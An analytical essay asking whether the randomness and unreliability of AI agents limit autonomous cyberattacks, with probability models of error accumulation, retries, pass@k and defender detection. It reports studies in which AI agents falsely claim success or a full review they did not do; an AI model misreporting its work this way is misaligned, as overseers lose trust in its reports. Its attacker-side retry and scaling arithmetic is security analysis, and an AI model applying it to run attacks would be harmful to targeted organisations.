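# Does the randomness of AI output limit autonomous cyberattacks?

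## What is nondeterminism, and why might it limit an attack?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes text. The program turns that text into an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file, adds the result to the record, and runs the model again. People use agents to write software and answer customers, and some have used them to break into computer networks.

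Language models are nondeterministic, meaning the same model can produce different output from the same input on different runs. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from a fresh start. Some of that output is wrong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described hallucination, in which a model invents results, as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The broader claim, called the reliability limit, is that attackers need people to check unreliable output, and that this restricts both the size and the autonomy of their attacks.

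### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves:

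| Temperature | Look up the order (score 2.5) | Escalate the case (1.35) | Ask for clarification (1.0) | Deny the request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and does something else in the rest. An unusual draw in a chatbot often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can lead to a different action. That action returns a different result, which changes the input to every later step.

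At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. That removes the random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same output, but often it doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

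The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The last digits of the scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these small shifts can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

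Engineers can fix this. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the model, though. In a separate test, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that such fixes have begun to appear in the software that companies use to serve models. The random draw, however, has become harder to control. According to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), the usual settings for reducing its randomness are unavailable or discouraged on current frontier models, the most capable ones. Even a perfectly repeatable model would face conditions that change between runs, such as edited web pages and connections that time out.

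### What happens when a model writes the same program several times

Nondeterminism is convenient to measure in ordinary programming, because tests show whether two programs behave alike. In an early systematic study, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023), Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 829 problems from three collections and took five solutions to each. At temperature 1, 75.76% of problems in the hardest collection had no test on which all five programs gave the same output, compared with 51.00% and 47.56% in the other two. At temperature zero, these figures fell to 43.64%, 27.40% and 18.29%. In the easiest collection, 39.63% of problems at temperature 1 yielded one program that passed every test and another that passed none. The main results come from GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so they are no guide to how models behave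 today.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using only settings that should give the same output every time. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% from one run to another. GPT-4o answered 88% of the college mathematics questions correctly in at least one of its ten runs, but only 44% in all ten. One of the smaller models, run on the researchers' own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, gave the same output every time, which fits the explanation that server load causes the variation.

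The differences between a model's runs may matter less than what stays the same. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three mid-sized open models write C++ programs for 851 competition tasks, three times per task, and ran the programs under tools that catch memory and arithmetic faults as they happen. The share of faulty programs changed little between the three rounds: 8.2% to 8.9% for one model, 8.5% to 10.3% for another and 9.5% to 10.0% for the third. For human solutions to the same tasks, it was 2.6%. (A different check, which searches for inputs that could break a program, gave rates that varied by up to 7.6 points.) The paper treats the steady fault rate as a property of the models, which seems right. But each round contained about 700 programs per model that compiled, enough for the average to stay within a point or two even if completely different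 programs failed each time. The stable averages therefore don't show whether a model keeps failing on the same tasks, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping that a second attempt will fix the first.

Agents' results also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes the results: scores from single runs of the same agent spread over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and some variation remained at temperature zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that the runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Some newer models look steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, the standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's grade over three repeats was 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for the older Sonnet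 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three repeats give only a rough estimate.

### Variation, error and false success

None of these figures alone shows that agents are unreliable in a way that would matter to an attacker. Variation means that runs differ, error means that the output is wrong, and false success means that an agent reports a result it did not achieve. Runs can differ without any error or false success, and an agent can also make the same error or false report on every run.

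*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that distinguishes variation from error. It scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1. The score is 0 only when the agent succeeds in half its runs.

A model can fail a task consistently. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same 100 tasks three times, passing 65 every time, failing 28 every time and getting mixed results on seven. Removing the variation would have made the results on those seven consistent, but wouldn't have fixed the 28 consistent failures. Output can also vary and still be correct. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote five programs for a problem about distances to telephone poles.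 All five passed every test, but they scored only 0.21 and 0.38 on two measures of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

False success, where an agent claims to have succeeded but has not, is the hardest of the three to handle because it hides the other two. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed with the actual state of the databases they were working on. In simulated airline and retail customer service, 45% and 47% of failures were false successes, such as telling a customer that a refund had gone through when it had not. The airline agents failed in 393 of 1,797 runs, so about one run in ten was a false success. In a telecoms version, where a simulated customer could check the system independently, only 3% of failures were false successes. Among coding agents that explicitly declared success or failure, the share was 75.8%.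 Advani also had other language models read the records of the customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65.

Newer models still have this problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading because it claimed a full review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). Misreporting the work done is slightly different from misreporting the result, as in false success, but the two are linked. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times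 as often as agents that read every file.

Still, agents can sometimes tell whether they succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents on handling objects with simulated robots, and the three configurations wrongly claimed success on 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed attempts. In these tasks, the robot can look at where the object ended up. How often agents falsely claim success seems to depend heavily on whether the task leaves visible evidence of its outcome, and this probably varies as much among cyberattacks as among other tasks.

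### The argument in premises

The case for the reliability limit has five premises.

1. An agent's output is sometimes wrong. Nobody seriously disputes this as a general matter, so the argument turns on how often it happens in work that resembles an attack. Success rates close to 100% in realistic cyber tests would refute the premise for practical purposes.
2. Errors accumulate over a campaign, because a campaign has many steps and one mistake can spoil those that follow. Evidence that agents recover from their mistakes, or that they finish long tasks about as often as short ones, would tell against it.
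3. The agent cannot always tell when it has failed. The studies of false success support this for office work and programming. It would lose its force if attacks turned out to be tasks where failure is obvious, or if the rate of false success fell sharply in later models.
4. So people must check the output. This step needs more than the first three premises. It also assumes that nothing except a person can do the checking, and that acting on a wrong result costs the attacker something. Results on repeated attempts, and on automatic comparison of independently written programs, could undermine the first assumption. Real campaigns that made a profit while ignoring their failures would undermine the second.
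5. People able to check are scarce. Reports of large attacks by very small or unskilled groups would be evidence that scarcity does not bind, at least at the sizes attackers have tried.

If all five hold, an attacker can add agents cheaply but cannot add checkers at the same rate, and the checkers set the pace.

The argument in the list depends on errors and on errors going undetected, not on nondeterminism, so a deterministic model that made the same mistakes would face the same limit. If anything, variation helps the attacker at the fourth step, because a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. A model that repeated itself exactly would keep failing in the same way as long as its surroundings stayed the same. The popular claim that randomness itself holds attacks back is therefore weaker than the claim that unnoticed mistakes do.

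Randomness could limit an attack's scale, its dependability or its autonomy. Scale is limited if people have to check each agent's report. If each check takes ten minutes, three people working eight hours a day can check 144 reports a day, whether they run 200 agents or 20,000. Dependability is whether an attack achieves the particular thing its operator wants. If an agent succeeds against 5% of targets, a campaign against 1,000 of them can expect about 50 victims, which may be enough for a criminal who will take money from anyone. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has a 5% chance of getting them. Autonomy is how far the agents can go before a person has to make a decision. The criminal could give the agents full autonomy and accept 950 failures, provided that failures have few consequences and the 50 successes are easy to recognise. The spy would probably want someone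 watching even if the success rate were 90%.

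## How do errors add up over a long task?

The argument's second premise is that errors accumulate over a campaign. In the simplest model, a task is a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. If one failed step makes the whole task fail, a two-step task succeeds with probability p × p, and an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

Small differences in p, the chance of getting each step right, then have a large effect on the chance of finishing the task. One published cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence, has 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all 32 in 19% of its runs (0.95³²). It would complete them in 72.5% of runs if it got each step right 99% of the time, and in 97% of runs at 99.9%.

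The formula can be rearranged to give the number of steps n that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s: n = ln s / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, increases that number to 693.

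### A half-life for AI agents

The same idea works with time when a task isn't divided into equal steps. Suppose a task takes time t, which we divide into n equal stretches, and the agent fails in each stretch with probability λt/n, where λ is a constant failure rate. The agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the stretches get shorter. The chance of success therefore halves every ln 2 / λ units of time, as in radioactive decay.

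In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this model to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR had given agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It used the results to calculate time horizons. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. If the failure rate per human minute is constant, this is the AI model's half-life.

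Ord drew constant-rate curves over the results for six agents. Overall, these curves fitted about as well as METR's S-shaped curves, though they have one adjustable number instead of two. They fitted better for some agents and worse for others. Ord ran no formal statistical test and called the results "merely suggestive".

The model also converts one horizon into another. The agent succeeds with probability s on tasks of length T when e^(−λT) = s, so T = −ln s / λ. Dividing by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

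T_s / T_50 = ln s / ln 0.5

| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 5 seconds |

Since 69 is a little more than 2⁶, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does.

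Ord could check only the 80% row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 1/4, while Ord's model predicts about 1/3. He attributed the difference to noise. But other AI models show a similar gap. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Part of the difference may come from errors in the human times, which METR (2026) expects to make its estimates of 80% horizons too low.

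Ord concluded that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which at a constant failure rate implies 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% at that length. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the slower decline may only reflect a mix of strong and weak performers.

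### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Ord has since changed his mind and now accepts that an AI agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), where S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without failing and c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this finding in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, putting k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

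If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, the agent is more likely to complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but less likely to complete shorter ones, than if the rate were constant. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds at a constant rate. Neither figure is very reliable. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR (2026) says its tasks cannot be used to estimate a 99% horizon, and that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

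It also isn't clear that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. A constant rate would imply 39% of twenty-minute tasks, the square of 63%, but the agent completes 47% because the easy tasks raise the average. The failure rate therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task, since they are compatible even with a rising rate.

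How long a task takes a person may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute ones. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

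### When agents recover from mistakes

In the pⁿ model, a single failed step ends the task. If the agent instead notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, a step fails only if both attempts do. With 95% success per attempt, the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing 32 steps is then 0.9975³², or 92%, compared with 19% without retries.

That result depends on the agent noticing its failures. If it catches only half of them and mistakes the rest for successes, the 92% drops to 43%. The result also depends on the second attempt being independent of the first, which can be untrue for small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that a record of a failed action made every small model it tested more likely to write the same action again.

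Larger models recover from their errors fairly often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error and 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. Some of that gap may exist because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks. The 20.6% also means that an uncorrected error often didn't ruin the task.

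An agent's ability to recover from a mistake seems to depend heavily on how specific the feedback is. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three agents running on early-2026 models turned visual designs into working websites and corrected 70.3% of their 590 errors. They recovered more than 85% of the time when the software returned a specific error message, such as one about faulty syntax, but only 17% of the time when the signal was ambiguous and concerned configuration. In the 32-step example with 95% success per step, recovery rates of 85% and 17% would give overall success of 79% and 26%.

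### When errors lead to more errors

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

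The chance of error on each turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse the models did on turn 100. This is probably because language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Larger models did better with a long record of earlier answers, but wrong answers in it still made them more likely to err.

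In models that reason at length before answering, accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which under the pⁿ model means about 99.99% accuracy per step. Frontier models now generally reason before they answer, so the effect of earlier errors on later answers is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025.

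In realistic work, a mistake can also change the environment in ways that last after the agent has forgotten it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The account would have kept the wrong name even if the agent had forgotten the episode. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that removing a mistake from the agent's history makes things worse in this situation.

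The same study by Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original errors. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, and the systems are fairly old. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which an agent spotted its mistake and went on to succeed. Still, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that current models could not reliably identify the first mistake in failed runs of 20 to 200 steps.

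### What happens on longer tasks

Success could fall more slowly than pⁿ if agents recover from errors, or more quickly if errors lead to further errors. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. A pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in long runs, the average share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task that involved following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. From that figure, pⁿ would predict 76% for sixteen steps, but the actual rate was 13%. All nine models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old.

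A step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each calculation used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model showed a larger gap. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which gave the model more to search through even before it made a mistake. These models were doing arithmetic, not acting as agents, but Zhao points out that a test recording only whether a task was completed could not have detected the effect.

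The broadest evidence on general work is more favourable to agents. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The success rates of the three strongest models fell less, from about 93–94% to 80–83%. If the chance of failure were constant for each minute a person would need, a 94% success rate on five-minute tasks would fall to 23% on two-hour tasks.

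Khanal and colleagues found that the success rates of some weaker models fell faster than the pⁿ model predicts. Qwen3 30B's rate fell from 75.8% on the shortest tasks to 22.2% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, against a predicted 33%. That prediction assumes the longer tasks have four times as many steps, but the number of steps varied a lot between kinds of work. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes sometimes needed only four to eight actions from an agent, while programming tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, the average score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest tasks, while the average for programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44. An operation that would take a person a week may therefore give an agent many chances to fail or only a few, so its length alone is weak evidence that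 the agent will need supervision.

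## Can repeated attempts make up for unreliable output?

An attacker can rerun an agent that fails. If rerunning works well enough, nobody has to check the agent's output, which weakens the argument's fourth premise. How well it works depends largely on whether the attacker needs one success or many in a row.

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that k runs all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that all k succeed, known as pass^k, is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but a 0.2% chance of five successes in a row.

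### Where the two measures come from

Pass@k became widely known through Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex 164 programming problems, each with tests that check whether a program works. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts, where one passing attempt was enough. Kulal and colleagues had already used pass@k in 2019.

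Pass^k comes from research on customer service agents, which companies want to handle the same request correctly every time. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the shop's tasks, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

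Neither result matches what the formulas give for the average success rate. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts. GPT-4o's chance of eight successes would have been about 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task. Applying the formulas to an average gives the wrong answer because tasks differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues printed three of their problems, which Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. On the hardest, 100 attempts give only a 39% chance of success.

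How much retrying helps depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks, as well as on its average success rate. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time on every task, ten independent runs give a 97% chance of at least one success, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.2%. If it succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 30%, but on a task picked at random those chances are 50% and 3.9%. Runs on a single task may also fail together more often than independent runs would, which reduces the benefit of trying again.

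Researchers deal with differences in difficulty by estimating both measures for each task and then averaging. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction in the first line is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With three successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting 30% into the simple formula gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k describes only the current model and does not predict or limit what the model could do after more training.

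### Which measure fits which campaign?

Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who needs only one success and loses nothing by failing. The spy in the earlier example has a 5% chance per run of getting one ministry's files, so he would need 45 independent runs for a 90% chance of getting them. On average, 19 runs would fail before the first success, and the ministry might notice one of them.

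Pass^k suits an operation in which every part has to work. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed many times if the defender keeps finding and expelling them. An agent that gets back in 90% of the time has a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row.

The criminal in the same example cares only about the total number of victims, so neither measure is quite right. If the runs are independent, that total is predictable even though the outcome of any single run is not. With 1,000 targets and a 30% success rate, it will usually fall between about 270 and 330.

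### How consistent are recent agents?

*τ-bench* is from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a newer test in which agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Several models solved most tasks at least once but few of them every time:

| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | 20 successes in 20 runs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
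| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.81% | 11.75% |

GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks and in none on 77. The other 386 went both ways. (44 tasks are only 8.7% of the total. The estimate in the table is higher because it gives partial credit for tasks with, say, 19 successes.)

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task was 46.89%. If it had a 58.31% chance of success on every task, its chance of 20 straight successes would be only about one in 50,000. The model must therefore succeed almost every time on nearly half the tasks and in only about one run in five on the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of 20 straight successes, at 47.53%.

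The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time also appears with even three runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell to between a half and a third when all three runs had to succeed instead of at least one. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 17 tasks in a method engineers use to simulate physical structures, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% when at least one of three runs had to succeed and 77.1% when all three did.

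Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 general research tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. The score combines consistency between runs, tolerance of technical faults and reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer agents estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

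Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability guarantees consistency only when accuracy is perfect, and that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The newest models may be more consistent, however. In the business tests, GPT-5.2's estimated rate of succeeding in all 20 of 20 attempts was a quarter of its average success rate, while GPT-6 Astra's was four-fifths. Rabanser and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 but not GPT-6 Astra. One set of tasks isn't enough to establish a trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, but I would not assume that consistency is still failing to improve.

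### Why unreliability may hurt defenders more

Many researchers think that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders can. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. An attacker needs only one success and can repeat a failed attack "with minimal consequences". A defender has to stop every attack, since a single miss may compromise the whole system, and also has to avoid false alarms, which can interrupt legitimate work. Software fixes written by AI need testing before anyone installs them, and Guo and colleagues expect this testing to require people. Installing fixes is also slow, taking hospitals 471 days on average, and attackers can take advantage of the delay.

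On this view, unreliability limits defenders more than attackers. An attacker's agent could still be useful if it was wrong 70% of the time. An automated defence, however, might take 100 actions a day, such as disconnecting a computer that looks infected. Even if it is right 99.9% of the time, it makes about 37 mistakes a year and has only a 5% chance of getting through a month without one.

Some of those 37 mistakes could be expensive. Lohn's example of a defensive failure is the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed computers across many industries and grounded airlines. The blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* adds that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive colleagues. An analyst who disconnects the wrong computer faces a review, but organizations tend to stop using an automated system that makes the same mistake. A defensive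 agent also gives attackers something new to manipulate.

The argument is strongest for defences that act automatically on working systems. Other defensive work tolerates failure as well as attack does. The same blog post describes Big Sleep, a Google project in which an AI agent looked for flaws in software and found a serious one in the database program SQLite. Automatic tools and human reviewers checked its claims, so a wrong suggestion wasted some effort but broke nothing. A defender searching its own software can therefore also benefit from repeated attempts. Whether unreliable output is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, and defenders do more of the work in which errors are harmful.

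Defenders also have some lasting advantages. Because they control their own networks, they can record what happens, limit what an automated system may do and reverse its mistakes. According to the blog post, these advantages should matter more in the long run, and Guo and colleagues also predict an advantage for attackers only in the short term. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of contests in which AI agents attack and defend, argues that researchers should settle such claims with experiments under matched conditions, not by modelling risk alone. That seems right, because the claim that failure has "minimal consequences" is an assumption, and there are two good reasons to doubt it.

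### False successes limit what retries can achieve

First, pass@k counts a set of runs as successful if any run succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and measured the difference. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used tests to find a working program. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from the extra attempts was lost.

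Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p, and that when it fails, it reports a success with probability f. If someone repeats the task until the agent reports success, the probability that the report is true is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, so making more attempts cannot improve its value. Advani found that 45% of failures in simulated airline customer service were falsely reported as successes. At that rate, 49% of reported successes would be real for an agent with p = 0.3, and 95% for one with p = 0.9. The rates for cyberattacks could be quite different.

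Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the effect with programs. They had models write at least 200 programs for each of the Codex problems and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then ran a much larger set of tests on the accepted programs to find the false successes. Weaker models produced more false successes. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

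Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted program a penalty of between 0 and 8. Attempts carried no penalty, but once mistakes did, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Easy problems yield a correct program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number was zero.

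*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This can be true alongside the earlier finding because stronger models also give fewer wrong answers. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, while a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer passes, about 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 19% of the weak model's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that adding more AI judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors.

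False successes are therefore evidence that unreliable output limits autonomous attacks, but this evidence weakens as agents improve. They also matter only to the extent that a wrong result harms the attacker.

### What if a failure alerts the defender?

Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker because the target may notice them. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and several of them concern failed attempts. A failure can reveal the attacker's goals, methods and computers. More attempts mean more chances of discovery, and defenders can sometimes trace an attack to its source and disrupt later ones. An attacker usually has to get past several defences, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack.

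A simple model shows how much this matters. An attacker runs an agent against one target until a run succeeds or the defender notices a failure. Each run succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defender notices with probability d and stops the attack for good. Otherwise the attacker tries again under the same conditions. The probability S that the attacker succeeds first is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of failing unnoticed and then succeeding later:

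S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This has the same form as the expression for false successes, with a noticed failure in place of a false report.

| Per-run success rate | Defender notices 1% of failures | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The attacker eventually succeeds if the defender notices no failures, but gets only one attempt if the defender notices every failure. Between these extremes, the odds of eventual success are the odds for a single attempt divided by d, the fraction of failures the defender notices. If the defender notices one failure in ten, the attacker's odds are ten times those of a single attempt. If the defender notices half, they are twice as high.

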